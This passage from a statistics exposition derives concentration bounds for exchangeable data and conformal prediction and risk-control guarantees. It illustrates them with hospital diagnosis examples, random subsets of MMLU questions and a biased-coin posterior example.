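whatever the value of Θ.

In the hospital example, both averages differ from the marginal mean by about 15 points in the same direction, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared error. We therefore don't need to know σ²_mix or anything else about how hospitals vary.

What remains is ordinary sampling noise. Given Θ, the difference is a sum of independent terms. Each calibration term has a range of length 1/n and each test term a range of length 1/m, so the squared lengths add up to

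n/n² + m/m² = 1/n + 1/m = (n + m)/(nm).

Hoeffding's inequality for sums of independent terms with different ranges gives a bound that is the same for every Θ. Averaging over Θ therefore leaves it unchanged:

P(|X̄_cal − X̄_test| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2t²nm/(n + m)).

Lin and colleagues prove an equivalent bound on the difference between a subset's average and the full set's average. Let N = n + m, and let X̄_N be the average of all N losses. Then X̄_cal − X̄_N = (m/N)(X̄_cal − X̄_test), so either bound implies the other.

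With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test patients, the 95% half-width is 6.1 points. This is √2 times the 4.3 points for the latent mean, because the test average adds as much noise as the calibration average. If the staff need only an upper limit for the error rate in the batch, they can add 5.5 points to X̄_cal. The next table shows the half-width for different batch sizes, with 1,000 calibration losses.

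| Test losses | 95% half-width for the batch mean |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 30.7 points |
| 100 | 14.2 points |
| 1,000 | 6.1 points |
| 10,000 | 4.5 points |

Small batches have wide intervals mainly because their own averages vary a lot. With 20 test patients, even unlimited calibration data would reduce the half-width only to 30.4 points. For very large batches, the half-width approaches 4.3 points because the batch mean is almost equal to the latent mean.

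Lin and colleagues show that this cancellation requires the coefficients of a weighted sum to sum to zero, unless the latent mean is constant. Other statistics can cancel too. For example, we could record 1 if the first of two patients has the larger loss, −1 if the second does and 0 if they tie. Swapping the patients reverses the sign, so the expected value is zero under every latent distribution.

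### Batches that are only finitely exchangeable

The bound just derived can fail without infinite exchangeability. We can relabel the two cards 0 and 1, and treat one as a calibration loss and the other as a test loss. With n = m = 1 and t = 1, the bound limits the probability that the two losses differ to 2/e, or about 74%, but they always differ.

Barber uses the original cards, marked 1 and −1, to make the same point about Hoeffding's proof. For two independent fair draws from these values, X₁ − X₂ has variance 2. For the cards, the difference is either 2 or −2, so its variance is 4. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality requires the expectation of exp(λ(X₁ − X₂)) to be at most exp(λ²). For the cards and small λ, this expectation is close to exp(2λ²), so the exponent is about twice as large as the proof allows.

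The correction is small for larger groups. Suppose that N losses in [0,1] are exchangeable, with average X̄_N. Given the unordered list of their values, the first n losses are draws without replacement from that list, so we can condition on the list as we conditioned on Θ in the infinite case. Any bound that holds for draws without replacement from every list also holds after averaging over lists.

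Serfling proved such a bound in 1974:

P(X̄ₙ − X̄_N ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/(1 − (n − 1)/N)).

The denominator in the exponent is less than 1 whenever n is at least 2, so this bound is stronger than Hoeffding's bound for n independent losses. Each draw without replacement leaves fewer losses unseen, so the sample average tends to be closer to the average of the whole list.

The proof follows the draws one at a time. Let Sⱼ be the sum of the first j losses minus j times X̄_N. The deviations of all N losses from their average add up to zero, so those of the N − j undrawn losses add up to −Sⱼ. The expected deviation of the next loss is therefore −Sⱼ/(N − j), which moves the sum towards zero on average. Dividing Sⱼ by N − j removes this drift, so the ratio Sⱼ/(N − j) is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its present value.

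The next draw can change this ratio only within a range of length 1/(N − j − 1). Applying the exponential argument behind Hoeffding's inequality to each draw gives

P(Sₙ ≥ s) ≤ exp(−2s²/V), where V = (N − n)² · [1/(N − n)² + … + 1/(N − 1)²].

Replacing V with the simpler and slightly larger quantity n(1 − (n − 1)/N) and setting s = nt gives Serfling's inequality.

To apply this result to a test batch, we again use the fact that X̄_cal − X̄_N is m/N times X̄_cal − X̄_test. We can start from either group, and starting from the smaller one gives the better bound. If k is the larger of n and m, then

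P(|X̄_cal − X̄_test| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2t² · nm/(n + m) · k/(k + 1)).

The only change from the infinite case is the factor k/(k + 1). For the two cards it is ½, which raises the bound above 1 and makes it true but uninformative. For two groups of 1,000 patients it is 0.999, which increases the half-width by 0.003 points. The staff's interval of plus or minus 6.1 points therefore requires only that these 2,000 losses be exchangeable. The staff needn't assume that the sequence could continue or that the hospital has a long-run error rate.

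### Unequal weights

Sometimes the losses should not all count equally. The staff might want to give more weight to recent calibration patients, for example. Barber studies sums of the form Σwᵢ(Xᵢ − X̄_N), where the weights wᵢ are fixed before anyone sees the losses. If some losses don't enter the sum directly, their weights are zero. For exchangeable losses in [0,1], her bound is

P(|Σwᵢ(Xᵢ − X̄_N)| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2t²/((1 + ε_N)Σwᵢ²)),

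where ε_N = (H_N − 1)/(N − H_N) and H_N = 1 + ½ + … + 1/N. For independent losses, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same expression without the factor 1 + ε_N, and with the common expectation in place of X̄_N. Because H_N grows like the logarithm of N, ε_N shrinks roughly like (log N)/N. It is 1 for two losses, 0.27 for ten and 0.0036 for 2,000.

Barber proves that the factor 1 + ε_N is unnecessary if no weight is negative. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 calibration patients are recent and count twice as much as the others. With 95% probability, the weighted average loss of all 1,000 is then within 4.5 points of the average over all 2,000 patients. With equal weights, the same bound gives 4.3 points. To compare the weighted calibration average with the test average, we have to give the test losses negative weights, so the factor applies and the half-width is 6.3 points.

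Negative weights matter because each draw changes the expected values of the remaining losses. Given the list, raising the first loss by one unit lowers the expected value of each remaining loss by 1/(N − 1), so the expected sum changes by the first weight minus the average of the remaining weights. If the weights are nonnegative and we reveal the losses in order of decreasing weight, the change at each step lies between zero and that step's weight, so the sum still satisfies Hoeffding's inequality. For the two cards, the weights are 1 and −1, so the change is 2, and its square is 4, twice the sum of the squared weights.

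*A Sharper Hoeffding Bound for Weighted Sums of Exchangeable Random Variables* (Lee and Kim, 2026) replaces 1 + ε_N with a smaller factor, approximately 1 + 3/(2N). It also proves that the factor must exceed 1 by an amount of order 1/N if the bound is to hold for all weights. The table compares the two factors with a lower limit on any valid factor.

| Number of losses, N | Barber's factor | Lee and Kim's factor | Lower limit for any factor |
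| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.273 | 1.162 | 1.111 |
| 100 | 1.044 | 1.015 | 1.010 |
| 2,000 | 1.0036 | 1.0008 | 1.0005 |

Lee and Kim first prove that the worst list contains only zeros and ones, because the average of a convex function over all orderings is largest at the extreme values. They then prove that the worst weights take only two different values. With such weights, the weighted sum, centred at X̄_N, is a multiple of the difference between two group averages. The hardest case for the theorem is therefore the comparison the hospital staff want to make between two groups of patients. The theorem implies Barber's Hoeffding bound, since Lee and Kim's factor is never larger than hers. They have also formalized their main results in Lean, a system that checks every step of a proof by computer.

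Barber also proves a Bernstein bound. If 100 of the 2,000 patients have a wrong diagnosis, this bound gives a half-width of about 2.9 points for the difference between the two groups, less than half of the 6.1 points from Hoeffding's inequality. But the bound depends on the variance of all 2,000 losses, and the staff don't yet know half of them. Barber leaves open whether an estimated variance can replace the true one in a bound that treats the weights symmetrically.

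Some experiments combine several factors, such as temperature and charging rate in a study of how batteries age. Testing every combination may cost too much, so researchers can instead choose some temperatures and some charging rates at random and test all combinations of those. Results at the same temperature are then related, so the selected combinations are not exchangeable as a single list, but they are exchangeable if we reorder whole temperatures or whole charging rates. *Concentration Inequalities for Exchangeable Tensors and Matrix-valued Data* (Cheng and Barber, 2026) extends the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds to this case.

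### Estimating an MMLU score from a subset of questions

Running a language model on a large benchmark can be expensive, so evaluators may want to use only some of the questions. Lin and colleagues used their six models' answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions to check how closely a random subset reproduces the full score. The target is the pooled score, the fraction of all questions that a model answers correctly. With n questions in the subset and N in the benchmark, the 95% half-width is

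√((N − n) ln 40/(2nN)).

For 5,000 questions, the half-width is 1.54 points, compared with 1.92 points for an interval that treats the answers as independent and ignores the size of the benchmark. Running 5,000 questions costs about 36% as much as running the full benchmark if every question costs the same. To guarantee a half-width of one point, evaluators would need nearly 8,000 questions.

Lin and colleagues compared these guarantees with the errors observed in random subsets. The observed 95% error in the table is the level that the error does not exceed in 95% of subsets. The last column shows how often the subset score differs from the full score by more than the guaranteed half-width, for the model where this happens most.

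| Questions in subset | Guaranteed half-width | Observed 95% error, average of six models | Observed 95% error, worst model | Misses, worst model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 8.51 points | 5.85 points | 6.17 points | 0.65% |
| 500 | 5.96 points | 4.10 points | 4.29 points | 0.70% |
| 1,000 | 4.14 points | 2.86 points | 2.99 points | 0.63% |
| 2,000 | 2.81 points | 1.94 points | 2.03 points | 0.67% |
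| 5,000 | 1.54 points | 1.06 points | 1.11 points | 0.65% |
| 10,000 | 0.73 points | 0.50 points | 0.52 points | 0.64% |

The guarantee permits misses in 5% of subsets, but no model had them in more than 0.7%. This is about what we should expect from Hoeffding's inequality. Subset scores vary most for a model that answers half of the questions correctly, for which the guaranteed half-width is about 2.7 standard deviations. A bell curve has about 0.7% of its probability beyond that distance. Several of the six models have scores fairly close to 50%, so their subset scores vary almost as much.

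Evaluators can derive the half-width without the infinite exchangeability that Lin and colleagues assume. We can treat a model's 14,042 answers as a fixed list of zeros and ones. Choosing questions at random makes the draws exchangeable, however much the subjects differ, and Serfling's inequality also gives a half-width of 1.54 points for 5,000 questions. The guarantee requires this random choice. If the benchmark lists its questions by subject, the first 5,000 would leave out whole subjects.

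Evaluators can also use a subset to compare two models. For each question, they record the difference between the models' scores, which is −1, 0 or 1. The average difference in the subset estimates the average difference on the full benchmark. The range of the differences is twice as wide as the range of the scores, so the guaranteed half-width doubles, to 3.1 points for 5,000 questions. The actual error is usually much smaller when the models agree on most questions.

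### Ability beyond the benchmark

Evaluators can estimate a model's score on all 14,042 questions from a subset of 5,000, but this estimate does not bound how far that score is from the model's accuracy on other questions. If they use the whole benchmark, they know the full score exactly, so its half-width is zero. The hierarchical intervals for performance on new subjects in the same four domains still have half-widths of 3.3 to 5.3 points.

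We can see why by writing the error in the subset score as an estimate of the marginal mean μ, the expected accuracy over the wider population of questions:

X̄ₙ − μ = (X̄ₙ − X̄_N) + (X̄_N − μ).

The subsampling bound controls only X̄ₙ − X̄_N. The latent fluctuation affects the subset and the full benchmark equally, so it cancels from that difference but remains in X̄_N − μ. If MMLU's subjects happen to suit a particular model, both scores will overstate its wider ability, and they can still agree closely. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because a random subset estimates the full benchmark's score with those errors included.

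As with the hospitals, learning about μ would take more subjects rather than more questions from the same 57.

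## Guarantees about the next loss: conformal prediction and risk control

A doctor about to see one more patient cares about that patient's diagnosis, not an average. The bounds for test batches are useless here because, with 1,000 calibration losses and a batch of one, the half-width is 136 percentage points, and no loss can exceed 100. The staff can still limit the probability of an error by letting the tool return several possible diagnoses in uncertain cases. Conformal prediction determines how many to return, and its guarantee for the next patient follows from exchangeability in a few lines.

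### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the tool gives every possible diagnosis a score that measures how badly that diagnosis fits the patient. For each new patient, the tool returns the set of all diagnoses whose score is at or below a threshold. The set misses if it leaves out the true diagnosis.

To choose the threshold, the staff compute the score Sᵢ of the true diagnosis for each of n calibration patients. To miss the true diagnosis for at most a fraction α of patients, they use the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. For α = 10% and 1,000 patients, this is the 901st smallest score. With fewer than nine patients at the same α, k is larger than n, so the tool has to return every diagnosis.

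Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the next patient's true diagnosis, and suppose that no two scores are equal. The next patient's set contains the true diagnosis exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If the scores are exchangeable, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set therefore contains the true diagnosis with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 1,000 calibration patients, this probability is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. Ties between scores can only increase it.

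The formula uses n + 1 because the next patient's score is ranked along with the n calibration scores. With ten calibration patients, nine of the ten scores are at or below the ninth smallest, but the next score falls at or below it with probability only 9/11, or 82%. The formula instead selects the largest score, which raises the probability to 10/11, or 91%.

This argument uses exchangeability once, to treat all ranks as equally likely. It doesn't require independence or a latent distribution, and the sequence could end with patient 1,001. But the scores might not be exchangeable if the staff had trained the tool on the calibration patients, because it would probably fit those patients better than new ones. Split conformal prediction avoids this by training the tool on separate data. In their textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos and colleagues note that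 it is enough for the calibration patients and the next patient to be exchangeable given the training data.

### Conformal risk control

A scan-reading program that misses one of a patient's five tumours has done better than one that misses all five, but a count of misses treats both as failures. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses of this kind. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss for patient i at setting λ. It lies between 0 and 1 and never increases with λ. In the tumour example, the program flags more of the scan as λ grows, so it misses fewer tumours. Write R̂ₙ(λ) for the average of the n calibration losses at λ. The method chooses λ̂, the smallest λ for which

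n/(n + 1) · R̂ₙ(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over all n + 1 patients if the next patient's loss takes its worst possible value, 1. For α = 10% and 1,000 patients, the average calibration loss has to be at most 9.91%. The theorem then guarantees that

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α.

It also requires that no patient's loss exceeds α at the largest setting, so that a safe choice always exists, and that the losses are right-continuous in λ.

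For the proof, let λ* be the smallest setting at which the average loss of all n + 1 patients is at most α. The staff can't compute λ*, because they don't know the next patient's losses. But the next loss is at most 1, so at any setting that satisfies their rule, the average over all n + 1 patients is at most α. Therefore λ* ≤ λ̂. Losses never increase with λ, so Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(λ*). This part of the proof holds whatever the joint distribution of the n + 1 loss curves.

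The remaining step uses exchangeability. The setting λ* depends on the n + 1 loss curves but not on their order. Given the unordered list of curves, the next patient's curve is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected value of Lₙ₊₁(λ*) is the average loss of the n + 1 patients at λ*. By the definition of λ*, this average is at most α. The bound holds for every list, so it also holds after averaging over lists, which completes the proof. Conditioning on the unordered list, as in Serfling's inequality, replaces the conditioning on Θ used for infinite sequences.

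If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses and 0 otherwise, the rule selects the same threshold as split conformal prediction. For other losses, it is rarely very conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1) when the losses are iid and have no jumps at predictable settings. The upper bound does not require the iid assumption.

They tested the method on 1,781 images of gut polyps from five public collections. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 1,000 images to choose a setting that should miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average, then measured the loss on the other 781. As with the random subsets of MMLU, the random splits were enough to make the images exchangeable. The mean loss over the splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Given that spread, the loss probably exceeded 10% in many individual splits, which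 the guarantee allows because it limits only the average.

### A guarantee for each type of hospital

If the patients belong to an infinitely exchangeable sequence, their losses are iid given Θ. Iid losses are exchangeable, so the theorem applies separately to almost every latent distribution:

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) | Θ] ≤ α.

In the hospital example, staff who calibrate the tool at their own hospital with α = 10% have at most a 10% chance of missing the next patient's diagnosis, whichever type of hospital it is. The tool can usually return a single diagnosis at a 5% hospital, but it returns longer lists at a 35% hospital because more of the calibration scores are high, which raises the threshold.

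If the 1,000 calibration patients instead come from 1,000 separately chosen hospitals, Θ is always the mixture of both hospital types, so conditioning on it adds no information. The threshold might then miss 2% of patients at the 5% hospitals and 18% at the 35% hospitals. The average miss rate would be 10%, so the guarantee would still hold for a patient at a randomly chosen hospital.

### How the miss rate depends on the calibration sample

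Even at a single hospital, the guarantee averages over the calibration samples that the staff might have drawn. Once they have drawn one and fixed the threshold, the prediction sets have a definite long-run coverage for that hospital's patients. Let F be the distribution function of the scores given Θ, and suppose it is continuous. A new patient's score is at or below the threshold with probability F(threshold), which is the long-run coverage. The values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are independent and uniform on [0,1], so the coverage has the distribution of the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, which is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

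With 1,000 calibration patients and α = 10%, the miss rate has a mean of 9.99% and a standard deviation of about 0.95 points across calibration samples, and it exceeds 10% in about 48% of them. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) shows that, for iid data in general, the expected distance from the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The Beta distribution does not depend on F, so it is the same at every hospital and also describes the long-run coverage when the hospital is chosen at random. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) uses de Finetti's theorem to prove this for infinitely exchangeable data. As the number of future cases grows, the fraction covered converges to a random limit with this Beta distribution.

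A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the tool for years may want its own miss rate to be at most 10%, with 95% confidence. This high-probability guarantee requires a higher threshold. The miss rate exceeds 10% exactly when the threshold is below the true 90% quantile of the hospital's scores. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of the 1,000 calibration scores, this happens when at least k of them are below that quantile. The number below it has a binomial distribution with mean 900 and standard deviation 9.5, and reaches 916 with probability just under 5%. The staff should therefore use the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st.

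Vovk proves both this binomial version and a simpler one from Hoeffding's inequality, which would require the 940th smallest score. By the transfer result, both also hold given almost every Θ. For other losses, the difference between the two kinds of guarantee can be larger. The method of Bates and colleagues required an average calibration loss below 6.6% to keep the risk at or below 10% with 90% confidence, while conformal risk control allows up to 9.91%.

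### When the calibration scores reveal the next one

An average miss rate of 10% allows much worse behaviour than the Beta distribution does. In principle, the miss rate could be 100% for one calibration set in ten and zero for the rest.

This happens if the scores are the numbers 1 to 100 in random order. Suppose the staff rank 100 patients by how badly their true diagnoses fit, use the ranks as scores, and shuffle the patients. They calibrate on 99 of them and treat the last one as the next patient. The scores are exchangeable, and for α = 10% the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score.

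The calibration scores include every number from 1 to 100 except one, so the next score must be the missing number. If the missing number is 90 or less, the 90th smallest calibration score is 91, and the next patient's set contains the true diagnosis. If it is 91 or more, the 90th smallest is 90, and the set does not contain the true diagnosis. The missing number is equally likely to be any of the 100, so coverage is exactly 90%. Given the calibration scores, however, the probability of a miss is either 0 or 1, and in 10% of cases it is 1.

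More calibration data doesn't help. If the values for 10,000 patients are the numbers 1 to 10,000 in random order, and we calibrate on 9,999 of them, a miss on the last patient is still certain for 10% of calibration samples.

Like the shuffled numbers in the previous section, these scores have no latent distribution, because independent draws would sometimes repeat a number.

A similar failure is possible with iid data if no separate training set exists. Full conformal prediction trains the model on the calibration patients and the next patient together, trying each possible diagnosis for the next patient. Its guarantee for the next patient needs only exchangeability, provided the training method ignores the order of the data. But Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which the calibration patients alone determine whether the next patient's score is high or low. For nearly a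 fraction α of calibration samples, the method then misses the diagnosis of every future patient. This can happen even though the patients are independent, because each score depends on the whole dataset and the scores are therefore dependent.

### Finite and infinite exchangeability

The same textbook states, in its section on iid and exchangeable data, that exchangeability alone is not enough to guarantee coverage given the calibration data. The proof for iid data needs the quantiles of the calibration scores to be close to the true quantiles, and with exchangeable data they may not be. One exercise is to construct an example of this, and the random ordering of 1 to 100 is a solution. *Learn then Bet* (2026), a paper on rules for when a person or program should intervene in an AI agent's work, makes the same point in an appendix.

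Yet Vovk's bound for iid data also holds for every infinitely exchangeable sequence. The two results are compatible because the textbook's chapters on conformal prediction assume only that n + 1 observations are exchangeable, and a finite sequence like this may have no latent distribution. In an infinitely exchangeable sequence, the quantiles of the calibration scores converge to the quantiles under Θ, not to those of the marginal distribution. The quantiles under Θ are the ones relevant to the staff, since the next patient comes from the same hospital.

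The results also condition on different things. Let D be the calibration data and r(D, Θ) the probability that the next patient's set misses, given D and the latent distribution Θ. Vovk's bound applies to r(D, Θ), which is the hospital's long-run miss rate at the chosen threshold. The textbook's statement is about r(D), the probability of a miss given D alone. When a latent distribution exists, r(D) is the average of r(D, Θ) over the values of Θ, weighted by their probabilities given D.

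These two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose that at half of all hospitals every true diagnosis has a score of 0, while at the other half the score is 1 for 20% of patients and 0 for the rest. With nine calibration patients and α = 10%, the threshold is the largest calibration score. If all nine scores are 0, the threshold is 0, and the long-run miss rate is 0% at the first type of hospital and 20% at the second. Nine zeros are certain at the first type and have a probability of 13% at the second, so observing them lowers the probability that this hospital is of the second type from 50% to 12%. The probability of a miss given the nine scores is therefore 12% × 20% = 2.4%.

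### From the latent distribution to the data alone

A bound on r(D, Θ) still limits r(D), by an argument that works for the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1. Suppose that r(D, Θ) exceeds some level a with probability at most δ. Let h(D) be the probability of this event given the calibration data:

h(D) = P(r(D, Θ) > a | D).

The average of h(D) over calibration samples is the overall probability of the event, so it is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, h(D) exceeds √δ with probability at most δ/√δ, which is √δ. In all other cases, the risk given Θ is at most a, except on an event whose probability given D is at most √δ, and there it is at most 1. Therefore

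r(D) ≤ a + √δ with probability at least 1 − √δ.

With 1,000 calibration patients, a nominal miss rate of 10% and δ = 0.25%, Vovk's simpler bound gives a = 15.5%. The probability of a miss given the calibration data is then at most 20.5% for at least 95% of calibration samples. Replacing √δ with another cut-off c can lower this limit, since h(D) exceeds c with probability at most δ/c. Taking δ = 0.02% and c = 0.4% lowers it to 16.9% and keeps the confidence at 95%.

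If δ shrinks as the sample grows, the limit approaches the nominal rate. With δ = 1/n and 100,000 calibration patients, the limit is 11.1%, with a probability of 99.7%. So under infinite exchangeability, a large calibration sample does give a guarantee conditional on the data alone.

For split conformal prediction, we can avoid the looser bound that Markov's inequality gives. The textbook's tail bound for the Beta distribution comes from an upper bound on the expectation of exp(t · r(D, Θ)) for positive t. The exponential function is convex, so replacing r(D, Θ) with its average given D, r(D), cannot raise this expectation. The tail bound therefore holds for r(D) too. With 1,000 calibration patients, r(D) is at most 13.9% for at least 95% of calibration samples, the same limit as for r(D, Θ).

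### How long the sequence has to be

Suppose that the n calibration patients and the next m patients are exchangeable, for some finite m > 1. Given the calibration data D, the next m patients are still exchangeable, so each has the same probability of a miss, r(D). The expected miss rate in this batch given D is therefore also r(D). Taking an expectation given D can't increase a standard deviation, so the standard deviation of r(D) is at most that of the batch miss rate.

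If there are no ties, the batch miss rate depends only on ranks, and all orderings of the n + m scores are equally likely. We can therefore calculate its standard deviation without a latent distribution. With p = 1 − k/(n + 1), its variance is

p(1 − p) · (n + 1 + m)/(m(n + 2)).

The table gives the resulting upper limits on the standard deviation of r(D) for α = 10%.

| Patients after calibration, m | Limit with 99 calibration patients | Limit with 1,000 calibration patients |
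| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.0 points | 30.0 points |
| 10 | 9.9 points | 9.5 points |
| 100 | 4.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Endless | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |

The random ordering of 1 to 100 reaches the limit of 30 points, because r(D) is 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise. If the staff can assume that their 1,000 calibration patients and the next 1,000 are exchangeable, then given their data, the probability of missing the next patient is usually within a few points of 10%. The sequence they assume to be exchangeable has to extend well beyond the next patient, but it doesn't have to be infinite.

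### Losses that can rise again

The proof of conformal risk control requires losses that never increase with λ, but some losses do. For example, a system may answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. If its confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, raising the threshold may increase the fraction of its answers that are wrong.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces monotonicity with stability. It compares a method that chooses a setting from n cases with a reference method that sees all n + 1. Suppose that choosing the setting without one of the cases raises the expected loss on that case by at most β compared with the reference method. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the next case is then at most the reference method's expected loss plus β. This step doesn't require iid data.

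The hard part is finding β. If the loss changes smoothly with the setting and the average loss crosses the target steeply enough, removing one case can move the chosen setting only slightly. Angelopoulos then bounds β by a constant divided by n + 1, again without assuming that the data are iid. His result for arbitrary losses between 0 and 1 on a grid of settings does need that assumption.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) also treats arbitrary losses on a grid of m settings. It applies Hoeffding's inequality at each setting and adds the error probabilities. It concludes that if the last setting's expected loss is within the target, the usual rule exceeds the target by at most about √(ln(2m)/(2n)), plus a smaller term, where n is the number of calibration cases. For 100 settings, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration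 cases and 1.8 with 10,000.

Aldirawi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires iid data. We can extend the random-ordering example to show that finite exchangeability is not enough. Suppose there are 10,000 patients and 51 settings. At each of the first 50 settings, exactly 1,000 patients have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, and we shuffle these losses separately for each setting. At the last setting, all losses are 0. The staff calibrate on 9,999 patients with a target of 10%. The rule accepts one of the first 50 settings only if at most 999 of these patients have a loss of 1 there, which happens exactly when the next patient also has a loss of 1. The rule therefore picks a setting that fails for the next patient whenever one exists, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. For iid data, the bound of Aldirawi and colleagues would limit the expected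 loss to 11.7%.

Under infinite exchangeability, the bound holds given Θ as long as the last setting is safe under that latent distribution. Being safe on average over hospitals is not enough. If the last setting's expected loss is 5% at half of the hospitals and 15% at the others, it meets a 10% target on average but exceeds it at the others.

### Separate guarantees for groups

The staff might want one guarantee for patients over 70 and another for younger patients. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, use the calibration cases in each group to choose a separate setting for that group. Once we know who belongs to which group, the patients within each group are still exchangeable, so the original proof applies to each group without requiring iid data. Aldirawi and Guo point out that the guarantees average over calibration samples and don't hold conditionally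 on the observed one.

With a target of 10% and fewer than nine calibration patients in a group, the rule has to use the largest setting, at which the tool returns every diagnosis. Aldirawi and Guo prove that any rule without randomisation that is valid for all exchangeable losses also has to choose this setting when the calibration patients have no losses at any setting. Suppose such a rule chose a smaller setting for eight calibration patients with no losses. We could then shuffle these eight with a ninth patient whose loss is 1 at that setting. The ninth would be the next patient with probability 1/9, so the expected loss would be at least 11.1%, above the 10% target.

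Vovk asks whether conformal prediction loses much by using only exchangeability when the data are iid. For groups this small, it can. The staff could fix a smaller setting in advance, use it if none of the eight calibration patients has a loss there, and otherwise return every diagnosis. For iid data in which a fraction p of patients have a loss at that setting, the expected loss for the next patient is at most p(1 − p)⁸, which is never more than 4.3%. The same limit holds for infinitely exchangeable data, given almost every Θ. Four calibration patients would be enough to meet the 10% target, since the expected loss would then be at most 8.2%.

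## What the confidence level means after the data are seen

The guarantees so far apply to the procedure before anyone sees the data. Once hospital staff have computed a 95% interval from their own patients, the probability that it contains their hospital's error rate can be much higher or lower than 95%.

Let C be the interval and D the data. Three different probabilities are easy to confuse:

- P(μ(Θ) ∈ C | Θ) is the coverage given the latent distribution. The hospital is fixed and the sample of patients varies.
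- P(μ(Θ) ∈ C) is the coverage averaged over Θ. Both the hospital and the sample vary.
- P(μ(Θ) ∈ C | D) is the posterior probability. The patients' results are fixed, and only the hospital is uncertain.

When we transfer an iid bound to exchangeable data, both kinds of coverage are at least 95%. The transfer result implies nothing about the posterior probability, which depends on the mixing measure ρ.

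### Nine heads in ten tosses

Suppose a box holds 99 fair coins and one coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random, so its probability of heads, Θ, is 0.5 with probability 0.99 and 0.9 with probability 0.01. They toss the coin ten times and get nine heads.

The standard exact interval for 0/1 data is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Abraham (2026) explains in *Exact, narrow and fast* that "exact" means that coverage is at least the stated level at every sample size, not only in the limit. For x successes in n trials, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1) to the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). For nine heads in ten tosses, it runs from 0.555 to 0.997. It includes 0.9 but not 0.5, so it contains the true probability of heads only if the coin is the biased one.

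A fair coin gives nine heads with probability 10 · 0.5¹⁰, or about 1%, and the biased coin does so with probability 10 · 0.9⁹ · 0.1, or about 39%. By Bayes' theorem,

P(Θ = 0.9 | nine heads) = (0.01 · 0.387)/(0.01 · 0.387 + 0.99 · 0.0098) ≈ 0.29.

Nine heads are about 40 times as likely with the biased coin as with a fair one, but fair coins are 99 times as common, so the probability that the coin is biased is only 29%. This is also the probability that the 95% interval contains Θ, because the interval includes the biased coin's value of Θ but not the fair coin's.

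This is consistent with 95% coverage because nine heads are rare. The table shows every possible result.

| Heads | Values of Θ in the interval | Probability of the result | Posterior probability that the interval contains Θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | neither | 1.1% | 0% |
| 2 to 6 | 0.5 only | 80.9% | 99.98% |
| 7 or 8 | both | 16.2% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.9 only | 1.4% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.9 only | 0.4% | 78% |

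The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities in the third, is 97.9%, which is the interval's coverage over random picks from the box. In general, average coverage is the mean of the posterior probability over all possible datasets. Coverage is also high for each type of coin, at 97.9% for a fair coin and 98.7% for the biased one.

Coverage limits how often such results occur. If an interval misses at most 5% of the time, Markov's inequality implies that the posterior probability of a miss is 71% or more for at most 7% of datasets, whatever ρ is. But someone who doesn't know ρ can't tell whether the data at hand belong to that 7%.

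For the same ten tosses, the posterior probability that the interval contains Θ depends on the mix of coins in the box. It would be 97.5% if half the coins were biased, 98.5% if ρ were uniform on [0,1], and zero if every coin were fair. The interval and its guaranteed coverage are the same in all these cases.

R. A. Fisher hoped to avoid this dependence on ρ with his fiducial argument, which applied the procedure's 95% to the parameter after the data were seen. According to *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (2026), later work showed that the argument is inconsistent in many cases and corresponds to a specific prior in the others. The paper proposes an intermediate kind of claim, which someone who has seen only the claim should believe to the stated degree, but someone who has examined the full dataset need not.

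### Opinion or fact

Statisticians of every school would accept the 29%, because here ρ describes the contents of a box. *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes* (2026), which favours methods without priors, agrees that the Bayesian posterior correctly updates a trustworthy prior. Statisticians disagree about cases like the hospital's, where nobody knows how error rates vary and ρ can only be someone's opinion.

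De Finetti thought that every probability was an opinion. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) describes his theory as one of prices for bets. A person's probabilities are coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Bets on tosses can be settled by looking at the coin, but no finite record of tosses would settle a bet that the coin's probability of heads is exactly 0.9. De Finetti therefore started from the tosses. Someone who would pay the same price for a bet on any sequence with nine heads in ten, whatever the order, has made a judgement about observable events. If they make the same judgement for sequences of every length, then by the theorem their prices determine a mixing measure. The "unknown probability" is then a convenient way to express these opinions, and the coin needn't have any such property.

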